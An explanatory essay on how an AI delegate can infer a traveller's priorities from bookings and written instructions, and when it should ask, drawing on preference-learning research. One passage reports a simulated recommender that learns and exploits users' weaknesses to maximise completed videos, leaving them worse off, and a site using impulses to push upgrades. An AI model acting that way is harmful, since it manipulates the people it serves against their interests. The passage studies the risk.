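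The delegate could tell the traveller the true chance of missing the connection and see whether their choice changes, but this works only if the traveller believes the figure. The delegate could also ask how likely the traveller thinks a missed connection is, or look for choices where the risk is known, such as an airline's offer to guarantee the connection.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

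Asking people to compare completed trips may not be enough to identify their priorities either, because someone can judge a trip by how well it turned out or by how sensible it was to book it. Knox and colleagues compare a safe action worth 0 with a gamble that has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. A person who judges outcomes prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Similarly, a traveller may report that catching the short connection was better than the 10-hour flight, which was better than missing it. The system cannot work out from that ranking whether to risk the short connection next time.

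A traveller who judges decisions would rate the caught and the missed connection equally, because both followed from the same booking. If the short connection was the right choice, both would rank above the 10-hour flight. The delegate can then learn from the ranking whether the risk was worth taking, if it knows that the traveller is judging decisions and that the traveller knows the odds.

The problem also arises when chance plays no part. When people compare parts of a journey by adding up the value of each step, a constant added to every step cancels out if the parts are equally long. A traveller's comparisons of three-hour stretches could therefore be the same whether each hour in transit is worth −1 or +1 to them, even though at −1 they want to arrive as soon as possible and at +1 they would rather never arrive. Knox and colleagues' regret model, which measures how far each part falls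 short of the best possible course, avoids this ambiguity because the best course is different in the two cases.

In their experiment with people, mentioned earlier, regret predicted preferences modestly better than summed rewards did. Participants learned what each event was worth in dollars, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and then compared pairs of short routes by a delivery van on a grid. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The typical probability given to a participant's actual answer was 50% for random guessing, 54% for summed rewards and 57% for regret, corresponding to average prediction losses of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.57.

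Both models led to near-optimal routes when they had about 180 or more preferences to learn from, but the regret model succeeded more often with fewer. The task involved no chance, so the experiment does not show whether luck affects how people judge a decision.

### Options the person never saw

The exchange rates calculated from the traveller's bookings also depend on the assumption that the traveller looked at both flights. If they filtered the results to flights under 10 hours before booking the $550, 8-hour flight, they never compared it with the $400, 12-hour one, so the booking doesn't show that an hour is worth at least $37.50 to them.

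*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person chose from. Some of these errors do harm, but others make the results no worse on average. Suppose a traveller always picks the best flight they see. If the delegate leaves out some of the flights they saw, it learns less, but the chosen flight is still better than the remaining ones. If it adds flights they did not see, it may mistake a flight the traveller would have preferred for one they rejected.

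Defaults make it likely that an AI system will misread a user's priorities from their choices. Suppose a booking site preselects the fast flight, and the traveller accepts it 80% of the time. If they always look at the alternatives, they prefer the fast flight 80% of the time. But if they look only half the time and otherwise accept the default, they choose the fast flight on 60% of the occasions when they look, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If they look only a quarter of the time, they choose it on just 20% of those occasions, so the same record could come from a traveller who usually wants the slow flight.

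The delegate can separate these cases by changing the default:

| How often the traveller looks | How often they prefer the fast flight | Accepts a fast default | Accepts a slow default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Half the time | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| A quarter of the time | 20% | 80% | 95% |

Even unlimited bookings with the fast default would show only the third column, but a few dozen with the slow default would make the difference clear. The calculation assumes that the traveller looks equally often under both defaults and does not read the default as a recommendation. A site can check part of this directly by recording which flights appeared on the screen, although the traveller may not notice every flight shown.

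### Impulse and considered judgement

People can also know and understand all the options and still choose something they would rather not have chosen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

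They model a user of an online platform as two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while *system 2* looks ahead. In their simplest version, the user goes through a series of posts or videos:

- After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- Each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.
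- Every item takes up time that the user could have spent on something worth *W*.

If an item is worth *v* on average while system 2 still wants more, the expected session length and the expected net value of a session are

length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second covers those that only system 1 wanted. The formulas apply when the net value is positive, because otherwise system 2 would not open the app.

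Suppose that *v* is 3 and *W* is 1. One user has *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9. On average, they watch five items they wanted and nine more on impulse, for a net value of 5 × 2 − 9 = 1. Another user has *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8. On average, they watch ten items they wanted and four on impulse, for a net value of 10 × 2 − 4 = 16. Both users average 14 items per session, and their session lengths have the same distribution, because swapping *p* and *q* does not change it. A platform therefore could not tell the two users apart by session length, however much data it had.

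If the first user's *p* rises to 0.92, the downside of the extra items outweighs the value of the session, and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this kind of effect to explain why someone might delete an app they had been using heavily. Until then, a platform that measured only session length would have seen its content apparently becoming more popular.

Changing the app can show how much of a user's viewing comes from impulse, which session lengths alone do not show. Suppose that turning off autoplay halves each user's *p* and leaves *q* the same. The first user's average session falls to about 6 items, and the second user's to about 11. The first user's larger drop shows that impulse accounted for more of that user's viewing. This test depends on autoplay affecting only system 1.

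The model also makes the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, which may not always be right. A traveller who plans to buy a basic ticket but pays for extra legroom at checkout every time may be giving in to an impulse, or may have remembered how uncomfortable the last flight was. In the second case, a delegate that always followed the original plan would book seats that the traveller has good reason to avoid.

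### Learning the bias and the preference together

A delegate can list several ways in which people might go wrong and calculate which combination of preferences, beliefs and biases best explains their choices, instead of assuming that they are rational apart from random noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward delayed by *d* days counts for 1/(1 + *k* × *d*) of its full value. With *k* = 1, someone would prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

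Some people discount future rewards in a way that makes their preferences change as a reward gets closer. A *naive* person does not expect this change, while a *sophisticated* person does. In one example, Alice is naive and takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but she passes a donut shop on the way and stops there instead. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A model that assumes random errors would treat Beth's detour as a mistake, but if she is planning around temptation, the detour is evidence that she wants to eat at the cafe.

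The program starts with a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs, type of discounting and noise, and updates all of them together. In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. Without hyperbolic discounting, it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

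Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. Of 50 participants, 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result does not establish that most people would agree, but it does suggest that people do not simply count visits. In another experiment, 120 participants rated explanations of a single trip after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had taken her route to avoid it.

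When other participants had no information about earlier trips or about what the person knew, they relied more on false beliefs to explain the route. Some thought that the person taking Beth's route had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program also rated false beliefs and other preferences as more likely explanations than temptation in these cases. A single path was not enough to show why the person had taken it, and neither the program nor the participants treated it as conclusive.

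These experiments compare the program's reasoning with that of human observers. They do not show whether either was right about what the person wanted, since the person was fictional. The program also avoids the impossibility theorem only because its list of possible people includes nobody who systematically pursues the opposite of their goals. Evans and colleagues chose a plausible list, but a bias missing from it could still lead the program to infer the wrong preferences.

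Even knowing a person's bias may not be enough to infer their priorities from their choices. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that it is not enough for people who discount hyperbolically, in almost any task that is certain to end after a limited number of steps. For every reward function, another one produces exactly the same behaviour but implies a different best plan for someone who discounts consistently over time.

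Their example of a gym membership can show how this happens. A person first decides whether to buy the membership, then whether to exercise, and enjoys the benefits one step after exercising. Going home is worth 0. With *k* = 1, consider two naive people:

| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person (Skalse and Abate's example) | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second person | 1 | −1 | 0 |

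At the start, the first person values buying the membership and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. The second values buying the membership and then going home at 1. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −1 to each of them (−16 + 30/2 for the first person). Both therefore buy a membership and then go home. A logit model based on these values also predicts that they make the same mistakes equally often, so observing any number of repeated choices would not tell them apart.

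Without discounting, however, exercising leaves the first person 13 better off overall, while the second person should just enjoy having the card. A delegate that booked exercise sessions for both would be right about only one of them. It could learn more by offering each person a binding session 30 steps in advance. The session would then be worth −16/31 + 30/32, or about 0.42, to the first person and −1/31 to the second, so only the first would want it. Offers like this can resolve a particular ambiguity, but some ambiguity would remain because Skalse and Abate's result also applies to the larger set of choices that includes the offer.

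### How much a wrong model distorts the result

An AI system will never have a perfect model of how its user chooses, so it matters how much a small error in that model can distort what the system infers about the user's priorities. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this by simulating people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. They inferred the simulated people's rewards once with the correct model of the bias and once with a model that treated all errors as random.

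In the small random environments they studied, a delegate using the wrong model often gave the true reward a lower probability, by their logarithmic measure, than it had before seeing any behaviour, so it would have done better to infer nothing. In one example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the larger reward is worth little to them.

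Some biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the learner modelled the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and the learner has to find out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead drives off the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and otherwise merges normally.

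| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained, in natural-log units | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.004 | 25% |

Before seeing the driver, the learner would give each reward function a probability of 25%, so it learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias was often enough to do better than the random-error model, even if the learner was wrong about how strong the bias was. But the learner still needs a precise model of a bias to get more information from it than from rational behaviour. All the people were simulated, so the researchers could choose a single bias and tell the learner what it was. Real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has described.

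*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that improving the model does not reliably improve the inferred weights. When actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small difference between the person's behaviour and the model can cause a very large error in the weights. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. It also does not apply directly to a choice from a short list of flights.

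Their second answer is more encouraging. If *θ* is the list of true weights and *θ̃* the list the learner infers, then

average of ‖*θ̃* − *θ*‖² ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*

The left side is the squared distance between the two lists, averaged over possible datasets. *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the person's actual choice probabilities differ from the model's. It is computed at the true weights, in the situations the person encounters. The number *c* describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. If a better model halves *D*, the upper limit on the average squared distance also halves, and the corresponding limit on the distance falls by about 29%.

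The result requires both the person and the model to be *strongly log-concave*, which roughly means that making an option more valuable never makes the person less likely to choose it after a certain point. Hong and colleagues found that this condition fails in a simple navigation problem but holds for many natural biases. In experiments with grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, including when they used a bias derived from real players' behaviour.

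This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A rational and an anti-rational traveller with the same goal behave very differently, so *D* is large and the formula allows a large error. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of weights fits the data best under the true model. Their result implies that a delegate with a nearly correct model will infer nearly correct weights, but it gives the delegate no way to tell from choices alone whether its model is nearly correct. It also does not limit how bad the resulting decisions can be, because a small error in the weights can matter a great deal in a new situation.

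### What response times can add

How long someone takes to choose may reveal how close the decision was. Psychologists often describe such choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. A larger difference in value between the options makes the evidence build up faster. When the person almost always makes the same choice, the average decision time is roughly inversely proportional to that difference.

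Suppose a traveller always agrees to pay extra for a flight that saves four hours, whether the extra fare is $100 or $150. These choices show only that they value an hour at more than $37.50. But if they decide twice as quickly when the extra fare is $100, the delegate can infer that the faster flight's value to them, minus the extra fare, is twice what it is at $150. If *r* is the value of an hour, then 4*r* − 100 = 2 × (4*r* − 150), so *r* is $50.

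The estimate depends on measuring only the time spent deciding. Suppose the traveller takes 6 seconds over the first question and 4 over the second, including 2 seconds reading each one. The decision times are then 4 and 2 seconds, and the estimate is $50. A delegate that did not subtract the reading time would get $62.50. The traveller must also be equally careful both times. The basic model is itself only approximate. Its simplest form predicts that both answers to the same question take equally long on average, but in the kidney study described earlier, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one.

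Response times do not remove the deeper ambiguities. An anti-rational traveller could take exactly as long over every choice as a rational one, because speed depends on the size of the difference between the options, not on which one they want. A quick choice may also mean that one option is much better, as in the drift-diffusion model, or that the traveller acted on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The delegate needs to know which explanation applies before it can use the time as evidence. It could also use written instructions, but it would have to interpret those as well.

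### The risk of learning someone's biases

An AI system can use a model of a person's mistakes to correct for them, but also to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. The user is more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences or exploits their weaknesses, for example with cliffhangers. The video's value to them depends only on how well it suits their preferences.

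A system that knew everything about the user and tried to maximise completed videos got the user to complete a video about 77% of the time, but left them about 2.4 points worse off per day than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got a completed video only about 46% of the time, but left them about 3 points better off. Among the systems that maximised completed videos, the one that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm, although it did more harm as it learned their weaknesses.

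Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas that determine the sizes of these effects, so the sizes do not predict what a real recommender would do. They conclude that an AI system should learn people's values directly instead of first learning their biases and then working backwards from behaviour. That is difficult for a delegate whose main evidence is a record of choices. If the delegate learns that a traveller buys upgrades on impulse, it can stop treating those purchases as evidence of what the traveller wants. A booking site that earns commission on upgrades could use the same information to offer them when the traveller is least likely to refuse.

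## Choices compared with written instructions

A delegate can also ask the traveller to write down what they want. People usually instruct AI systems this way, by giving a language model written instructions called a *prompt*. Written instructions can cover situations that never came up in the traveller's bookings. But the traveller has to know their own priorities and put them into words, including how much of one thing they would give up for another.

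### Predicting choices between lotteries

Ellis and Huang compared the two sources in an online experiment with 267 adults in the United States. The subjects chose between lotteries, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4, so they had to trade average payment against risk. The main part had four steps:

1. Each subject chose from 13 pairs of lotteries.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look at their 13 choices while writing.
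3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should receive the instructions or the choices.
4. They chose from 13 new pairs that were similar to the first ones.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, then predicted the new choices. One copy received only the instructions and another received only the earlier choices. The subjects had a reason to write carefully, because a lottery that one of the agents picked for them could determine their bonus. Ellis and Huang compare these predictions with two others:

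| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A standard statistical model fitted to those choices | 75% |

Random guessing would have been right half the time, so both the instructions and the choices helped. The choices led to about one more correct prediction in every 30 than the instructions did. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but few users would notice it. On easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, predictions were 99% correct with the choices and 95% correct with the instructions. On hard pairs, the figures were 69% and 67%.

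The statistical model describes each subject with two numbers, their choice consistency and their aversion to risk, *ρ*. Apart from a tiny constant that handles payments of zero, it values a payment of *x* dollars at

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

A lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of these values, and the logit model turns the difference in value between two lotteries into the probability of choosing one over the other. If *ρ* is zero, only the average payment matters. As *ρ* rises, each extra dollar counts for less and safe options become more attractive. Someone who prefers a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4 must have a *ρ* of at least about 0.2, much as a booking puts a limit on the value of an hour. Given the same 13 choices, this simple model did as well as Claude, so the task did not need a language model.

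### Who gained most from showing their choices

Choices had the largest advantage over written instructions for people whose preferences are hard to summarise. Under the statistical model, as in any version of expected utility theory, multiplying the chances of winning in two lotteries by the same number should not change which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4 should therefore also prefer a 25% chance of $3 to a 20% chance of $4, because both chances have been divided by four. Many people instead prefer the certain $3 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4 in the second.

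Ellis and Huang looked for four inconsistencies of this kind. For subjects who showed none of them, the agent with the choices was right about 78% of the time and the one with the instructions about 77%. For subjects who showed all four, the figures were 67% and 61%. This is weak evidence that the advantage of choices grows with these inconsistencies, because the trend was only marginally significant. But such a trend would make sense, because someone who always picks the higher average payment can say so in a sentence, while someone whose attitude to risk depends on the odds may not know that it does.

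The subjects' written instructions poorly described even the choices they had already made. Claude predicted the first 13 choices from these instructions with only 70% accuracy. Using instructions it had written itself from those choices, Claude predicted 80% of them correctly. More importantly, Claude's instructions were about as useful for predicting the new choices as the first 13 choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the subjects' averaged 239. Most of the useful information in the choices can therefore be put into words, but the subjects had difficulty doing so.

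The quality of the instructions matters even when an AI system writes them. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its predictions were 71% correct when it used its own instructions, no better than with the subjects' instructions, and 74% correct when it used Claude's. A booking delegate could draft a description of the traveller's priorities from their record and let them correct it, which may be easier for them than writing one from scratch.

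### Choosing what to send

The subjects were not good at judging whether their choices or their instructions would serve them better. Most (61%) decided to send their earlier choices, but 36% of all subjects picked the agent that predicted them less accurately. Nearly half of those who sent their instructions would have done better with their choices. The instructions that subjects sent were also less accurate on average than the ones they decided not to send.

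Most of these mistakes came from wrong expectations. When Ellis and Huang asked the subjects to guess how well each agent had done, 82% had picked an agent they thought had done at least as well as the other. But people tended to exaggerate the difference between the agents, and those who sent their instructions were wrong on average about which was better. When explaining their choice, 76% mentioned the AI's ability, and only 49% mentioned their own ability to communicate what they wanted.

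The 36% may make people's judgement look worse than it was. With only 13 new choices, one or two lucky predictions can decide which agent scores higher. A subject could have picked the agent that would do better over hundreds of choices and still count as wrong.

The subjects' later choices are also an imperfect standard. As with the kidney decisions, subjects would probably answer some questions differently on another day, and an agent loses a point when it avoids a subject's mistake.

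The experiment favoured the choices because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so the agent could apply the record directly. Outside the experiment, a traveller who writes "I sleep badly near traffic" gives a delegate something it can use for hotels even if the record contains only flights. But the experiment also favoured the instructions, because the researchers excluded six people who wrote useless ones, such as "select A", and a real delegate would have to serve those people too. They also excluded 23 people who had pasted in text, to make sure that the subjects wrote their own instructions.

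### The same goal in different words

Instructions can lead to different results even when everyone wants the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that bargained over a used car, one set for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal divided $4,000 between them. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked, and their bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 their agents won.

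The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation in results, and characteristics of the writers, which the agents never saw, explained about 17%. Bronevetsky (2026), summarizing a talk by Imas in *Agentic Interactions*, gives 73% as the share that could be predicted from who wrote the instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports in its abstract that the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. It calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality.

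A delegate should therefore be careful about inferring priorities from the style of an instruction. Someone who writes a timid strategy may care about money as much as someone who writes an aggressive one, but know less about bargaining or instructing an AI agent.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then traded real goods on their behalf. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in the interviews. After accounting for asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what sellers earned, and it did not help buyers either.

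These results are compatible, because Anthropic only compared aggressive instructions with other instructions, while participants in the car experiment wrote whole strategies. In Anthropic's market, the asking price seems to have mattered more than the tone of the instructions, which makes sense if agents can follow a price more easily than a tone. But people who asked for more may have owned better things. The market was also small and friendly, and everyone in it worked for Anthropic, which made the agents.

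The employees were no better than the lottery subjects at telling which agent served them well. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 sold for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet of the 28 people who had Opus in one trial market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Another agent guessed its user's taste correctly but bought a snowboard identical to one the user already owned, apparently because nobody had told it about the first.

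### When an agent takes a priority too strictly

An agent can also misapply an honest instruction. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products on a simulated shopping site. In one experiment, they gave six models a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user values highly-rated products."

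Once the description of the user mentioned a priority, other features lost most of their influence on the agents' choices. Cherep and colleagues compare these descriptions to switches. If the description said that the user valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always chose the product labeled as recommended by experts, and mostly ignored price and customer ratings. If it said that the user distrusted experts, the label had almost no effect.

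Some agents behaved similarly without any description of the user. Llama 4 Maverick was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper, and 93 points more likely when both products had the same rating. The agents seemed to compare ratings first and use price when ratings did not decide the choice, much like a person with lexicographic priorities. In a separate test, larger differences in price or rating had little more influence than modest ones.

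If the traveller says that time matters more than money, such an agent might treat this as a strict ranking and choose the 8-hour flight over the 10-hour one at $400, even if the shorter flight cost $800 instead of $520. Writing "I would pay about $50 to save an hour" at least gives the agent a limit on how much more to spend, although Cherep and colleagues did not test whether agents follow amounts like this.

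Their results do not show how often the agents chose wrongly. In the main experiments, the two products differed by at most 10 points out of 100 in rating and 50% in price, and a person on a tight budget may well want the cheaper of two almost equally good products every time. The researchers also collected choices from 30 people for comparison, but did not give them a description of a user's priorities. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

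### When words and choices disagree

In the lottery experiment, Claude predicted 72% of the new choices correctly when Ellis and Huang gave it both the earlier choices and written instructions, compared with 74% from the earlier choices alone. A delegate with both should be able to do at least as well as one with either alone.

The problem arose when the instructions and the choices led to different predictions. In those 891 cases, Claude followed the instructions 66% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so only 40% of the time.

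Predictions from the choices and from the instructions differed in about 26% of cases. Each pair had only two lotteries, so exactly one prediction was right in each of these conflicts. Since predictions from the choices were 3.3 percentage points more accurate overall, they must have been right in about 56% of the conflicts, and predictions from the instructions in about 44%. Given both sources, Claude was right in 52% of the conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 59%. GPT-5.4 may have recognised some of the cases where the instructions were the better guide, but the difference between 59% and 56% could also be chance.

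Ellis and Huang suggest that the models differ because Anthropic's training method explicitly prioritises the goals a user states. They did not test this explanation, and the two models differ in many other ways. A user who supplies both choices and written instructions may get different bookings from different models, without knowing which source each model gave more weight.

A delegate has good reasons to follow a user's written instructions. Suppose a traveller writes "stop booking me extra legroom" after buying it on most of their past flights. If those purchases were impulsive, the instruction is meant to prevent another one, and a delegate that overruled it because of the record would defeat its purpose. Instructions also convey a change in priorities faster than choices do. A traveller who has lost their job can say so in one sentence, whereas a delegate that learns only from bookings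 might need several expensive ones before it adjusts. And an instruction can rule out something that has never happened, such as a connection in a country the traveller is not allowed to enter.

The main reason to follow a user's choices is that they show how much of one thing the user will give up for another, which a phrase like "time matters more than money" leaves out. Choosing also requires actually giving something up, while anyone can write that they always prefer the greener flight. Ellis and Huang point out that their lotteries avoided two well-known reasons why people's words and actions differ: the wish to make a good impression and the pull of immediate rewards.

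Whether to follow the traveller's choices or their written instructions therefore depends on why the two disagree. The choices are better evidence if the traveller worded the instructions badly or left something out, but the instructions are better evidence if the traveller chose against their own judgement. The lottery experiment mostly tested the first kind of conflict, so its result in favour of choices may not apply to impulse spending.

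The form of an instruction can help a delegate decide how to use the record of the traveller's past choices. "Never book a connection shorter than an hour" sets a limit, which the delegate should respect even if the traveller once took a shorter one. "I prefer fast flights" leaves open how much the traveller would give up for a faster flight, so the delegate can estimate that from the record without contradicting the traveller. An instruction that contradicts the record, such as the one about legroom, usually means the traveller wants something to change.

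### Combining both with separate error rates

When a user's written instructions and choices are both imperfect evidence of the same priorities, an AI system can use both. It can calculate how probable each would be at every possible exchange rate between those priorities, then update its estimate of the rate.

A statement can be treated as a kind of choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a framework by Jeon and colleagues (2020), in which a person giving any kind of feedback picks from a set of things they could have done or said. For a comparison, the set is the two options. For a correction, it is all the changes the person could have made, and for a rating, all the scores they could have given. The framework also has a *grounding function*, which specifies the behaviour each piece of feedback refers to. For example, a correction that replaces one leg of a journey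 refers to the journey with the new leg.

The logit model can then give each kind of feedback its own choice consistency. If *w* is the list of weights, the delegate's posterior is

P(*w* | choices, words) ∝ P(*w*) × P(choices | *w*, *β*₁) × P(words | *w*, *β*₂)

where *β*₁ is the consistency of the choices and *β*₂ that of the words, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

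Suppose the delegate again considers the rates $30, $50 and $70 an hour, and has updated on the traveller's two bookings with a consistency of 0.02 per dollar. The traveller now says that time matters more than money, when they could have said the opposite. If people use such phrases loosely, the probability of this statement might be 30%, 50% and 70% at the three rates. If they use them carefully, it might be 10%, 50% and 90%. The delegate's estimate depends on which it assumes:

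| Evidence | $30 an hour | $50 an hour | $70 an hour | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bookings | 25% | 40% | 34% | $52 |
| Bookings and a loose statement | 15% | 39% | 47% | $56 |
| Bookings and a careful statement | 5% | 38% | 58% | $61 |

As before, the $520 flight is worth booking only if the traveller values an hour at more than $60. A delegate would book the slower flight if it assumed the statement was loosely worded, but if it assumed the wording was careful, it would book the faster flight, which the traveller has already turned down.

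*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating how reliable people are can seriously distort the inferred reward. It recommends estimating the consistency of each kind of feedback from real data instead of using a standard value. This improved the results even when people made systematic mistakes that the logit model does not describe. The most informative kind of feedback also depended on the person. Demonstrations became less informative than comparisons when the demonstrator performed very badly.

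A delegate could estimate how reliable someone's instructions are by checking how well they predict choices it has already seen. In the lottery experiment, instructions that fitted a subject's earlier choices better also tended to predict the later ones better (correlation 0.43). If a traveller's description of their priorities fits nearly all their past bookings, the delegate can rely on it more for a new kind of trip.

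Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the words and the choices are independent once the weights are known. A traveller who rereads their bookings before writing instructions may describe what they booked, including the mistakes. The delegate would then count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

A separate error rate also does not explain why an instruction conflicts with the record. The traveller who wants to stop buying legroom would fail the reliability check, because the instruction contradicts most of their past purchases. A delegate that trusted the instruction less for that reason would keep buying the seats. To avoid this, it would have to leave the legroom purchases out of the check, or allow for impulse buying in its model of how the traveller chooses.

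## When the delegate should act and when it should ask

Even a delegate with a good estimate of the traveller's exchange rate will sometimes be unable to tell which flight the traveller would prefer. It can book the one that looks better or ask. The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble a question would cause the traveller.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the delegate again considers every rate between $37.50 and $60 an hour equally likely, and a new flight saves three hours but costs $150 more than the cheapest one. If an hour is worth *r* dollars, the new flight leaves the traveller 3*r* − 150 dollars better off. The average rate is $48.75, so the expected gain is

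3 × 48.75 − 150 = −$3.75

Without more information, the delegate should keep the cheaper flight.

A delegate that knew the exact rate would book the new flight whenever *r* was above $50, which has a probability of 10 / 22.50, or about 44%. In those cases the rate averages $55, so the average gain is 3 × 55 − 150 = $15. Otherwise the delegate would keep the cheaper flight and gain nothing. Its expected gain would therefore be 0.444 × 15 = $6.67. Keeping the cheaper flight without asking gains nothing, so knowing the rate is worth $6.67.

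A reliable answer to "Would you pay $150 to save three hours?" is worth as much as a rate stated by the traveller, because the delegate only needs to know whether the rate is above or below $50 an hour. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value falls to $4.96.

The delegate should ask only if the question costs the traveller less than this expected value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, drawing on the decision theory of Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). At $48.75 an hour, $6.67 is worth about eight minutes of the traveller's time, so a quick question is usually worthwhile here, though it may not be if it interrupts a meeting.

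In practice, an agent can only estimate these values. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) generates several possible questions and several possible actions, then asks the best question if its estimated value is higher than that of the best action. Messages over a set number of words incur a penalty that grows steadily with length, which discourages long questions.

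Whether the delegate should ask a question also depends on what else the traveller has to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that compete for one person's attention. If the traveller will answer only one message today, the delegate should ask a question about a hotel worth $20 before one about a flight worth $6.67. While it waits, the delegate can look for the missing information itself or work on something else.

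### Worst-case regret and irreversible losses

The expected gain depends on all rates in the range being equally likely, which two bookings cannot establish. A delegate that doesn't trust its probabilities can instead minimise the worst possible *regret*, meaning how much worse off the traveller is than with the best booking. The regret is at most $30 if it keeps the cheaper flight (when an hour is worth $60) and at most $37.50 if it books the new one (when an hour is worth $37.50), so it should again keep the cheaper flight.

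The two rules agree here because both compare the fare with the middle of the range. They can disagree when some rates are more likely than others. If the delegate has reason to think high rates are more common, so that the average is $52, the new flight has an expected gain of $6. The regret rule would still reject it because the limits of the range have not changed.

The regret rule can also give too much weight to remote possibilities. Suppose the delegate adds a 1% chance that an hour is worth $80. Keeping the cheaper flight could then cost the traveller $90, so a delegate following the regret rule switches to the new flight, even though the expected gain from switching is still −$2.81. The rule is therefore most useful when the delegate knows the limits well but knows little about the probabilities within them. When the probabilities are reliable, maximising expected value leaves the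 traveller better off over many bookings.

Both calculations treat the booking as final. If the delegate can undo only one of the bookings, it may do best to make that one first, even if it expects that option to be worse. Suppose the new flight costs only $140 more, which makes its expected gain $6.25. Its ticket is nonrefundable, but the traveller can cancel the cheaper ticket for free and will answer messages tonight. The delegate can book the cheaper flight now and switch if the traveller says yes. This plan has an expected gain of $11.85, nearly twice that of booking the new flight immediately. It loses this advantage if the new flight's fare rises by about $11 before the traveller answers.

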